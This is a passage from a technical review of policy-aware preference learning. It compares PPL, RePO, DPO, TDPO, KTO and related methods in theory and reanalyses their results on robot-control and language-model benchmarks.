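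Sorting the recordings into preferred and rejected segments also makes each group unrepresentative. The hasty program carries the block in 25% of the attempts that reach that decision, but in 37.5% of those that succeed. If raters prefer successes, the program will look more careful in its preferred segments than it is. This may help the robot, since it pulls π towards actions that worked, but the average is no longer the sequential KL in the theorem.

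The approximation has a larger gap because it counts only deviations inside the recorded segment. The theorem also covers everything the behaviour policy would do afterwards, which is why we would expect it to help with unfinished segments. In the example with the two grips, the dataset keeps nothing after the grip, so the approximation would have no later steps to use. The exact method could run each program again from that point, if somebody had kept the programs and a robot or simulator to run them on.

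### How much the policy label changes

The recorded data determine μ⁺ and μ⁻ in the approximate formula, so they stay constant during training. Each gradient step raises the probabilities of the preferred segment's actions and lowers those of the rejected segment's. The labels affect only how strongly each pair counts, not the proportions of these changes.

For example, with two-step segments, L and α set to 1, and the two scores otherwise equal, the pair has a weight of 0.5 without the labels. If the preferred segment's policy gave its second action a probability of 0.9 and the rejected segment's policy gave its second action 0.3, the weight rises to 0.75. If these probabilities are swapped, it falls to 0.25.

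These weights can still affect the final policy. When the gradients from different pairs conflict, training settles where the weighted gradients cancel out. The reference probabilities in DPO are also constants that change only the weights, and they strongly influence what DPO learns.

But a recorded action's probability may reveal little about the quality of the policy that chose it. Suppose all the programs controlling a robot arm add bell-shaped noise of the same width to their intended movements. The probability of a recorded movement then depends only on how far the noise pushed it, so a good program and a bad one would have policy labels with the same distribution. The labels would make the estimate of the divergence less noisy, but the learner could not use them to tell which program was better.

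In an appendix, Cho and colleagues give another version of the score, which uses the full KL divergence at each recorded state. In this version, the policy label does change the direction of training. Suppose the careful program tossed the block in a preferred segment, and π currently carries half the time. The contrastive term based on recorded actions makes tossing more likely, while the one based on the full divergence makes carrying more likely, because the careful program carries 75% of the time. The full version still uses only the recorded states, and it also needs the probabilities of actions that the policy did not take. For a robot arm, this may mean storing only the centre and width of a bell curve, but for a language model it could mean storing 50,000 probabilities for every token.

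Pseudo-labels contain no information about the policy at all. A policy that was certain to take each recorded action gave it a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so μ disappears from the formula. (For continuous actions the missing term is infinite, but it doesn't depend on π either, and the algorithm leaves it out.) What remains is

$$\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\pi(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})\Big].$$

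Each action now counts once for its own step and again, with weight 1/L, for each of up to L steps before it. If L is 5, the first five actions in a 64-step segment have total weights of 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and the other 59 each have a weight of 2. The pseudo-label version of PPL is therefore almost the same as CPL with α doubled, except that the opening steps have less weight.

### Counting the same deviation repeatedly

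If γ is 1, a deviation just after the end of a 64-step segment counts 64 times in the exact loss, because the regrets of successive steps overlap. In Mei and colleagues' identity, the total value lost from the starting state includes each deviation only once.

The approximation largely removes this problem. Dividing by L makes the correction for any single step too small, because it replaces a sum of later divergences with their average. But the corrections for up to L earlier steps include each deviation, so it counts about once across the whole segment, or less than once if it occurs near the beginning. However, the score for a single step no longer equals its regret. A recorded mistake still lowers the segment's score through its own log probability, in addition to its effect on the contrastive term.

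### When PPL becomes CPL or DPO

If L is 0, the learner does not look ahead, so the contrastive term vanishes and PPL becomes CPL. The exact loss also gives CPL's score if the behaviour policy is identical to the policy being trained, since all the divergences are then zero.

The relation to DPO is looser. Cho and colleagues state that PPL recovers DPO if the reference policy produced all the segments. Putting π_ref in place of μ⁺ and μ⁻ does turn each later action's term into DPO's log ratio, log(π/π_ref). However, every action also has its own log π term, which has no reference probability to go with it. Once L steps have passed, each action contributes

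$$\log\pi(a\mid s) + \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

which is CPL's score plus DPO's. If an episode consists of a single answer, there are no later actions, and the reference policy disappears from the loss completely. The result is then DPO with a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability.

### Other KL terms in preference training

The ordinary RLHF penalty also compares policies token by token, even when its formula refers only to whole answers. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL divergence to show that the divergence between two language models over whole answers equals the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over texts the first model writes.

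The order of the two policies determines what data is needed to estimate the term. The ordinary penalty puts the trained policy first, so estimating it requires new text from that policy, whereas PPL's term puts the behaviour policy first and can be estimated from existing recordings. The ordinary penalty always pulls towards the same reference policy, while PPL's term uses a different policy for each segment and changes sign when the segment is rejected. Some newer methods keep the ordinary reference policy but adjust the penalty within an answer. *Se-DPO* (2026), for example, varies the penalty's strength by position, so the model can move further from the reference at some tokens than at others.

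A closer relative has the opposite sign. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, score each token by its advantage under the reference policy, meaning how much better it is than the reference policy's average choice. Their method, TDPO, looks for the policy that maximises this advantage minus a KL penalty in each state. For that policy,

$$A^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a) = \alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

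Suppose the reference policy chooses each of two tokens half the time, the improved policy chooses the good one 90% of the time, and α is 1. The log ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51 under the reference policy. Adding the divergence of 0.51 gives advantages of 1.10 and −1.10. These must average zero because advantages are measured relative to the reference policy's own average.

TDPO adds the divergence because it compares a token with the reference policy's average in the current state, so a lower average makes the token look better. PPL subtracts the divergence because it compares an action with optimal behaviour and then deducts a penalty for mistakes in later states. TDPO's optimal policy is also a more limited target than DPO's, since each token's value assumes that the reference policy writes the rest of the answer.

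The first version of TDPO adds these divergences to the scores of both answers. Training then tends to increase the divergence from the reference policy on the preferred answer and reduce it on the rejected one. Zeng, Liu and colleagues wanted only the second effect, because they had found that under DPO the divergence grew faster on rejected answers. Their second version therefore treats the preferred answer's divergence as a constant when calculating the gradient. It also gives the whole KL term an adjustable weight, usually 0.5. On a dialogue dataset, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way was 67% accurate, compared with 59% for DPO, and gave more varied answers. Larger weights limited the divergence more but made it harder to increase the reward.

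| | Ordinary RLHF penalty | TDPO, second version | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy in the divergence | Trained | Reference | Behaviour |
| Second policy | Reference | Trained | Trained |
| Pull of the KL term on preferred behaviour | Towards reference | None | Towards behaviour policy |
| Pull of the KL term on rejected behaviour | Towards reference | Towards reference | Away from behaviour policy |

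If the reference policy wrote both answers, the KL terms of TDPO and PPL therefore have opposite effects on the rejected answer. A table of objectives in Kim and colleagues' paper obscures this difference because it prints TDPO's KL term with the wrong sign. They adapted the public TDPO code for their experiments, so the misprint may not have affected the results.

### The version for language models

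Kim and colleagues adapt the theorem to the usual objective for language models, which replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Their method is called RePO. The behaviour-policy regret becomes

$$\mathrm{Reg}^\mu(s,a) = -\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \bar D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\right].$$

The reference policy appears in the first term but not in the sequential KL. When μ replaces the optimal policy π* for one decision, the loss in value is the average of α[log(μ/π_ref) − log(π*/π_ref)]. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves α times the divergence of μ from π*, as before.

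RePO's loss is PPL's with log(π/π_ref) in place of log π. It differs from DPO's loss only when the answer is split into steps. If the whole answer counts as one action, there are no later steps and the two losses are identical, whichever model wrote the answers.

To estimate the sequential KL, Kim and colleagues average over all the remaining steps of the recorded answer. For step t of an answer with T steps, the score is

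$$\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})}{\mu(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})}\right].$$

Pseudo-labels again remove the need for μ. This also makes it easier to learn from a model with a different tokenizer, whose stored token probabilities would not match the new model's tokens.

Averaging over the remaining steps puts much more weight on the end of an answer than PPL's fixed look-ahead does, because few steps remain near the end and each has a large share of the average. If every token is a step, log π for the first token of a 100-token answer has a weight of 1, compared with about 1.7 for the 50th token and 6.2 for the last. The last few tokens of a maths solution often contain the final answer, so RePO could behave differently from DPO just because it gives those tokens more weight, even if the policy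 labels contributed nothing.

Kim and colleagues also argue that RePO inherently favours complete solutions. They give a lemma that the last step of an accepted answer has no more regret than the average at an earlier, unfinished step, provided the behaviour policy is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference. The proof reverses a sign, and the lemma is false as stated. It fails, for example, if the behaviour policy is optimal, α is 1, and at an early step the behaviour policy chooses the better of two options 90% of the time while the reference policy chooses each half the time. The average regret at that step is −0.37. (Regret can be negative here because V* includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy.) If the last step only ends the text, which both policies do with certainty, its regret is 0, which is higher. RePO may still favour complete solutions in practice.

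## Tests of policy-aware learning in robot control and language models

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, the benchmark Hejna and colleagues had used for CPL. They recorded partly trained control programs attempting each task with random noise in their movements, and cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. Half of the datasets came from a single program that succeeded about 50% of the time. The other half also included attempts by a worse program, which succeeded about 20% of the time. An automatic rater compared every pair of segments in the dense datasets, but made only one comparison per segment in the sparse ones.

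The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks. Each underlying score is the peak of a learning curve averaged over four training runs. P-IQL is the method with an explicit reward model.

| Data | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One program, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Two programs, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
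| Two programs, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL has the highest average in every row. Six tasks and four datasets give 24 comparisons. PPL came first in 14, P-IQL in nine and imitation in one. PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24.

Much of PPL's lead over P-IQL comes from one task, picking an object out of a bin. On the sparse data from two programs, PPL succeeded at this task 83.8% of the time, P-IQL 48.0% and CPL 18.0%. PPL leads P-IQL by an average of 5.5 percentage points over all 24 comparisons, but by only 2.6 points when bin picking is excluded. Even a tie with P-IQL would be a good result for PPL, which has about 6% as many parameters because it trains no reward model or value functions.

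PPL had a lower success rate than P-IQL at opening a door (34% against 44% on the sparse data from two programs), even though PPL collected the highest return. Cho and colleagues blame the simulator's hand-written reward, which a robot can exploit without completing the task. They also suggest that PPL, unlike the other methods, benefits from sparse comparisons spread over more varied behaviour. But P-IQL's average also rises from dense to sparse data. With data from one program, P-IQL gains 6.0 points and PPL gains 3.5. With data from two programs, P-IQL gains 5.5 points and PPL gains 8.7.

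### CPL's weak results

CPL is the most informative comparison because it is PPL without the terms for later mistakes. In these experiments, simply imitating the preferred segments beat CPL in 21 of the 24 comparisons, which is surprising because CPL was well ahead of imitation in Hejna and colleagues' experiments.

When one program had made all the recordings, PPL still led CPL by 17 points on the dense data and 21 on the sparse data, compared with 23 and 26 when there were two programs. A policy label can't help the learner tell programs apart when there is only one, so mixing programs can account for at most 6 points of the lead on the dense data and 5 on the sparse data.

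Cho and colleagues also ran both methods on Hejna and colleagues' original datasets, which have one program per task, and PPL's lead almost disappeared. PPL averaged 65.0% on the dense data and 63.1% on the sparse data, against 64.0% and 61.9% for CPL, and each method won six of the 12 comparisons. Hejna and colleagues had originally published averages of 66.6% and 67.9% for CPL, higher than either method achieved in these runs.

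So the new single-program data hurt CPL in some way that the old data didn't. Hejna and colleagues' code cut off recordings after the robot succeeded, while Cho and colleagues kept the rest. Cho and colleagues also skipped a step in which the automatic rater trains on all the recordings before labelling them, which may have made their labels noisier. A third difference is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. They list a dropout rate of 0.25 for reproducing CPL and zero for the other experiments. Cho and colleagues conclude that PPL is more robust than CPL to changes in the data. That may be true, but on these datasets the robustness would be to something other than an unknown mixture of policies.

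### True labels and pseudo-labels

Cho and colleagues tested the policy labels more directly by training PPL with pseudo-labels instead, which treat every recorded action as certain. This made PPL only slightly worse on the dense data from one program, but substantially worse on the dense data from two programs. This pattern is what the theory predicts, and it is the best evidence in the paper that policy labels help.

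The same test suggests that most of PPL's lead on the single-program data comes from something other than information about the behaviour policy. PPL with pseudo-labels has no such information, yet it did nearly as well as full PPL where CPL was 17 points behind. Apart from the first few steps of each segment, this version of PPL is almost the same as CPL with α doubled. Both methods used an α of 0.1, so the obvious control is CPL with an α of 0.2. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the larger α.

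True labels could help on the mixed data even without identifying which program was in control. Both programs' movements included noise of the same width, 0.3, so stored probabilities that describe only this noise would not distinguish the programs. They would still affect training. PPL multiplies the rejected segment's score by 0.5, so the two segments' labels don't cancel, even on average. For a robot arm whose movements consist of four numbers, this would add about 2.6 to every pair's score difference and reduce the weight of an evenly scored pair from 0.5 to about 0.07. This shift would be about the same with one program or two, so it doesn't explain why the labels mattered more on mixed data. Shuffling the labels between segments would keep the shift but remove any information about the programs, which would show how much the shift and the information each contribute.

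### Preferences from a trained critic

These tests replaced the human rater with the critic (the value-estimating part) of an agent that always succeeded. The critic labelled the segment with the lower estimated regret as preferred.

This choice favours PPL and CPL over P-IQL, whose reward model assumes that raters add up the rewards they see. Real raters might judge more by outcomes, in which case P-IQL could do better. Its nine wins are more impressive because the labels didn't follow its assumption.

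Using the critic's labels should not favour PPL over CPL, however, because they should be close to optimal advantage, which is what CPL assumes. PPL corrects for later mistakes that these labels should not reflect. Its better results therefore can't show that its model of preferences is more accurate. They are more consistent with the contrastive term acting as a useful regulariser that keeps the policy near the behaviour in preferred segments.

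The effect of using human labels is hard to predict. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared crowdsourced human labels with the most common kind of synthetic label on three tasks in which a simulated figure stands, walks or runs. The synthetic labels were a good substitute in some circumstances but not all. The two kinds of label could also produce similarly good policies without agreeing closely on individual pairs. Cho and colleagues' ranking of methods might therefore stay the same with human raters, even if people often disagreed with the critic.

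### Learning while acting

Policy labels are easiest to collect when the robot learns by practice, because the training program already has the probabilities used to choose each action. Cho and colleagues tested PPL in this setting on five of the six tasks, all except bin picking. PPL started from scratch and took a million steps in the simulator. At regular intervals it compared segments from its newest policy with segments from one of the previous 25 policies, and trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

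The test compared PPL with PEBBLE (2021), which learns a reward model from preferences and begins with a period of exploration without feedback. PPL reached similar success rates with 8.8% as many parameters and no exploration period. This shows that a direct method can work online, but not that the policy labels were responsible for PPL's performance, since the test did not include CPL or a version of PPL with pseudo-labels. Cho and colleagues also found that the results were quite sensitive to which segments they chose for comparison.

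### A test by another group

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent replication in *PAWS*. They saved four versions of a control program at different stages of training, from poor to good, and took the same number of recordings from each. They consider this more realistic than adding random noise to each movement, because a clumsy human operator tends to be clumsy throughout a recording. Cho and colleagues also designed PPL for data from several policies of varying quality.

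The paper compares several methods, including CPL and a variant called CPL+KL, which it describes as "related to PPL". The table shows average success rates on ten MetaWorld tasks over ten training runs.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| CPL+KL | 42.1% | 67.3% |
| PAWS | 50.8% | 78.3% |

Adding the KL term made no visible difference. Nor did it for four simulated walking and running robots, where the gaps between CPL and CPL+KL were within the margin of error. CPL+KL may differ from PPL in its details, so this isn't an exact replication, but there is no sign of the 23- to 26-point lead that Cho and colleagues found on mixed data. CPL also did much better here, beating imitation by 10 points with 500 comparisons.

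The labels in this test came from the best program's log probabilities, which again match CPL's assumption. But Taranovic and colleagues also recruited ten people, who each compared 50 pairs of segments for two tasks. CPL succeeded at pressing a button 47.5% of the time, and CPL+KL 49.0%. For opening a door, the rates were 55.6% and 54.8%. The margins of error were 7 to 10 points, so these results don't rule out a modest benefit.

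PAWS, the method that did best, uses no policy labels. It learns an advantage function from the comparisons, then imitates the recorded segments, giving each one a weight that grows exponentially with its total advantage. When Taranovic and colleagues weighted individual steps instead, the average success rate with 500 comparisons fell from 78% to 67%, or to 63% with a different network. They attribute the drop to the comparisons constraining only a segment's total advantage, since many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the labels equally well.

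Weighting whole segments may also be a rough substitute for knowing the policy. If one policy produced the whole segment, a high total suggests that the policy is good and that its other actions in the segment are worth copying too. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method would lose this advantage if segments mixed good and bad actions.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that methods with a learned reward model generally did better on fixed datasets than direct methods, including CPL.

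### RePO on language models

Kim and colleagues tested RePO, the version for language models, on Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used two datasets:

- **General requests.** Four Qwen models answered about 16,000 requests. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and the best one was paired with one of the other three at random.
- **Mathematics.** A single 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem. Each pair contains a correct solution and an incorrect one. The main text gives a total of about 69,000 pairs, and the appendix about 63,000.

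Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), one of the comparison methods, needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not pairs. It doesn't use the behaviour policy. Let r̂ be an answer's implicit reward, as in DPO, and z the average implicit reward of the model's own answers. KTO increases σ(r̂ − z) for good answers and σ(z − r̂) for bad ones. An answer has the most influence when r̂ is close to z, and very little when r̂ is far from z in either direction. DPO, in contrast, gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, some of which may be mislabelled.

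The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and accuracy on the GSM8K and MATH problems, all as percentages. GPT-4.1 judged the Arena-Hard responses.

| | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B | GSM8K, 1.7B | GSM8K, 4B | MATH, 1.7B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.4 | 25.4 | 61.7 | 78.8 | 48.5 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 23.4 | 44.5 | 77.3 | 87.9 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
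| KTO | 30.4 | 63.9 | 79.7 | 90.8 | 54.4 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 27.1 | 60.1 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| RePO, pseudo-labels | 26.6 | 59.9 | 80.7 | 91.1 | 54.8 | 65.7 |

RePO beats DPO in all six columns, but KTO beats RePO in four of them. RePO did better on AlpacaEval 2, another test of general requests. With the smaller model, its raw win rate was 43.7%, against 38.9% for KTO and 25.8% for DPO. With the larger model, it was 60.1%, against 33.9% for DPO, with KTO in between.

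Kim and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with five random samples of each model's answers. At 4 billion parameters, KTO had a higher average than RePO on all five sets of problems, including 66.7% against 63.8% on MATH. At 1.7 billion, KTO led on three sets, though its lead on GSM8K was only 0.1 points. RePO led on the other two, AMC23 and Minerva, which contain problems unlike those in the training data. Because the repetitions used the same trained models, they measure random variation in generating answers but not in training.

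RePO's lead over DPO in mathematics is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and its pseudo-label version, and gave them a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. DPO might have scored higher if they had tuned it too. In another experiment in the paper, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% on MATH after DPO, 7 points more than in the table. RePO's score was the same in both, so its lead shrinks from 8.9 points to 1.8. The comparison on general requests is fairer, because every method used the same learning rate and Kim and colleagues tuned the settings specific to each.

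### What the language-model results owe to policy labels

Policy labels are of little use in the mathematics data because one model wrote every solution, adding a word to a text always has the same result, and the labels depend only on whether the finished solution is correct. RePO's gains there probably come from how its loss weights the parts of a solution, or from the training settings. In support of this, the pseudo-label version does as well as the full version on GSM8K and MATH, even though it has no information about the behaviour policy.

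The general requests are a better test, because four different models wrote the answers. Here true labels raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.2 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the larger one. On Arena-Hard they changed the score by half a point or less, and on MT-Bench the pseudo-label version scored slightly higher with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The improvement on AlpacaEval may be real, but it is much smaller than RePO's lead over DPO.

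Kim and colleagues also trained Llama models on the mathematics data. Llama and Qwen split text into tokens differently, so the researchers used pseudo-labels for the Llama models. The Llama results therefore cannot be due to policy information.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| After DPO | 44.5% | 13.5% |
| After KTO | 61.6% | 19.5% |
| After RePO with pseudo-labels | 62.2% | 21.3% |
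| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 82.0% | 42.2% |
| After DPO | 77.6% | 34.6% |
| After KTO | 84.6% | 42.8% |
| After RePO with pseudo-labels | 80.4% | 46.5% |

RePO improved the base model on both problem sets. It made the instruction-tuned model better at the harder MATH problems but slightly worse at GSM8K. On Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat DPO on most problem sets. The loss is therefore useful on models from other families, even when it contains no record of who wrote the solutions.

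Across the robot and language-model experiments, policy information explains a modest share of the gains. True labels clearly helped PPL on data from two programs, and they may have helped RePO on answers from four models. PPL's lead over CPL on data from one program and RePO's gains in mathematics need another explanation, such as a larger effective α, more weight on later steps or better-tuned settings.

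### Solutions with the ending removed

Kim and colleagues explain RePO's success in mathematics differently. They argue that people distrust an unfinished solution because it might still go wrong, and that a loss based on regret already accounts for this. To test this, they took correct solutions, cut off the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, and added pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. If RePO already favours complete solutions, these pairs should help DPO but not RePO.

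With about 30,000 extra pairs, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7% for the smaller model and from 85.2% to 88.6% for the larger one. RePO's accuracy barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3% and from 90.6% to 91.0%. DPO's token scores also became more similar to RePO's.

A simpler explanation fits these results equally well. A shortened solution is identical to the complete one up to the cut, so the shared tokens cancel in DPO's loss. That leaves only the missing ending, apart from any end-of-text token, and training makes that ending more likely. With DPO, the extra pairs therefore train the model to imitate the last part of correct solutions. RePO's ordinary loss already puts several times as much weight on the last few tokens as on the first, so the extra pairs should help it less. This would happen whether or not people judge solutions by regret, and the experiment involved no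 human raters.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving DPO the same token weights as RePO without RePO's other changes. They could also spread RePO's weight evenly over the solution. If that removed the benefit, the emphasis on endings would be its likely cause.

### Other uses of a policy's probabilities

Some recent methods use policy probabilities for a purpose that doesn't depend on how people judge. As a language model trains, its answers become less like those in the original comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model for this change by weighting answers by the ratio

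$$\frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)},$$

where the original policy is the one that wrote the answers. Suppose the original model gave answer A a probability of 0.01 and answer B 0.06, while the current model gives them 0.02 and 0.03. A gets a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0.5, because the data contain too little of A and too much of B.

An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), adds weights to DPO based only on the current model's probability. In the example, it would give B more weight than A, although B is already overrepresented. The 2025 paper shows that WPO's weights are correct only if the original model gave every answer the same probability. Even so, WPO consistently improved on DPO in the paper's experiments.

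This approach uses the behaviour policy's probabilities in a standard statistical way, to make old data resemble a sample from the current policy. PPL and RePO instead use them to reinterpret what a rater meant by a preference, which helps only if raters take the policy's later mistakes into account.

Developers who can still collect labels can also use policy probabilities to decide what raters see. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* selects segments that the current policy is likely to produce, because feedback on outdated behaviour may no longer be relevant to what the agent does. For language models, *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) interpolates between policies to generate the answers that raters compare. The aim is to make the learned reward a better guide to what people value.

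## What an explicit reward model and fresh samples add

Suppose a prompt has two sensible answers, A and B, and a nonsensical one, C. The reference policy gives A about 60% of the time and B about 40%, and produces C once in a million attempts. Raters compare only A with B, and they prefer B 73% of the time. With α at 1, DPO's loss is lowest when B is 1.81 times as likely as A, whatever the probability of C.

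| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | Almost 0 | 0.12 |
| Policy 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 6.3 |

Policies 1 and 2 have the same DPO loss, although policy 2 writes nonsense half the time.

A reward model trained on these comparisons has to extrapolate to score C, but the KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong score. If A scores 0, B scores 1 and C wrongly scores 5, the best policy for these scores produces C less than once in ten thousand samples. C would need a score of about 14.3 to reach a probability of one half. A smaller α weakens this protection, and at α = 0.1 a score of 2.3 is enough for C to reach one half.

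The second stage also samples answers from the policy being trained, so if that policy starts to write C, C appears among the samples. Under policy 2, each C has a log ratio of log(500,000), or about 13, which raises the penalty sharply. DPO calculates log ratios only for the recorded answers, which never include C.

### How much the data must cover

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO in 2024 and found that PPO performed better. They argued that the policies RLHF can find are a subset of those that minimise DPO's loss, and are often better than the rest. Their example assumed that raters always agree, which implies unlimited differences in reward. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues proved a similar result without that assumption.

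They use the idea of *coverage*, which measures how well the data represent the answers that a policy might give. In their analysis, the reference policy writes the answers that raters compare. *Global coverage* holds with constant C if

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every answer and every possible policy π. This amounts to the reference policy giving each answer a probability of at least 1/C.

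Suppose DPO's implicit reward has an average squared error of ε on the reference policy's answers. If global coverage holds, the policy DPO produces falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to C√ε. If coverage fails, some policy whose implicit reward is equally accurate on those answers has an objective value of minus infinity.

The proof uses three answers, and the reference policy never gives the third. Suppose α is 1 and the implicit rewards of the first two are both 0.1 too low. Their probabilities are then about 90% of the correct values, which leaves nearly 10% for the third answer. Because the reference policy never gives that answer, the KL divergence is infinite. IPO can fail in the same way.

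Training against a reward model has a safeguard if the scores lie between −R and R. The best policy for those scores cannot have a lower objective than the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. Rearranging this inequality gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{2R}{\alpha}.$$

The data therefore need to cover only policies within this distance of the reference, a weaker condition that Song and colleagues call *local coverage*. It is realistic to assume that a reward model's scores are limited, since developers often clip or normalise them. DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit, because a log ratio can be arbitrarily large.

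A real language model gives every answer some probability, so global coverage technically always holds. But C must be at least as large as the astronomical number of possible answers, which makes the guarantee for DPO useless. The guarantee for reward-model training can also be weak. Song and colleagues point out that if a policy has a KL divergence of ε from the reference, an answer it gives probability p can be up to about e^(ε/p) times as likely as under the reference. With a divergence of 1 and a probability of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000.

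Song and colleagues also tested whether fresh samples help without a reward model. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from answers that the current policy writes. Nobody has to label these answers. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| | Win rate, 1.4B model | KL divergence, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B model | KL divergence, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
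| DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty helped, but HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO. Uncontrolled drift from the reference policy therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of DPO's disadvantage.

### New pairs from old comparisons

*Online DPO* trains on new pairs of answers from the current policy. Many developers do this in a few large rounds and call it iterative DPO. In one experiment in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model went through three rounds. In each round, a separate 8-billion-parameter preference model labelled the new answers, and the training data also included half of an existing preference dataset.

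New labels from people would add information about their preferences, but labels from a reward model trained on the original comparisons don't. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training with such labels still works better than DPO on the original data. Like Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, they prove that the two approaches have the same optimum under ideal conditions.

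They then compared offline and online DPO on the Reddit summaries. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and learned from the same human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. The loss and the training settings stayed the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

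Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO trains for longer | Equal numbers of training steps | Online DPO still ahead |
| Extra samples make training easier | Nearly three times as much data for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Only summaries from the reference policy, labelled by GPT-4o | A further online round still improved the DPO-trained model |
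| Reward models generalise better to new kinds of answer | Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset | Reward model already more accurate there |

They also doubt that coverage explains the whole gap, partly because both methods used the same regularisation. The shared regularisation is weak evidence against Song and colleagues, because online DPO calculates the log ratios for answers the policy has just generated, which corrects the problem in the A, B, C example without changing the loss. HyPO's failure to match PPO is better evidence that something besides coverage contributes to the gap.

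Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. In a maze, for example, checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. If a reward is simpler than the policy it implies, a learner may need fewer comparisons to learn the reward than the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

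If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where another online round improved the DPO-trained model by only about one point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A simple judge cannot calculate this score without the human summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this case.

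These results fit other explanations too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset can cover them much better. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a reward model gains nothing from recognising that two differently worded summaries mean the same thing. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as larger ones did. This finding is more specific to the theory, since it suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

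### Which model has the harder task

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that cannot represent what they have to learn. The table gives the paper's results for unlimited comparisons and exact training.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best behaviour | Both methods find the best policy | DPO does at least as well |
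| Policy cannot | Reward-model training does at least as well | Either method can win |

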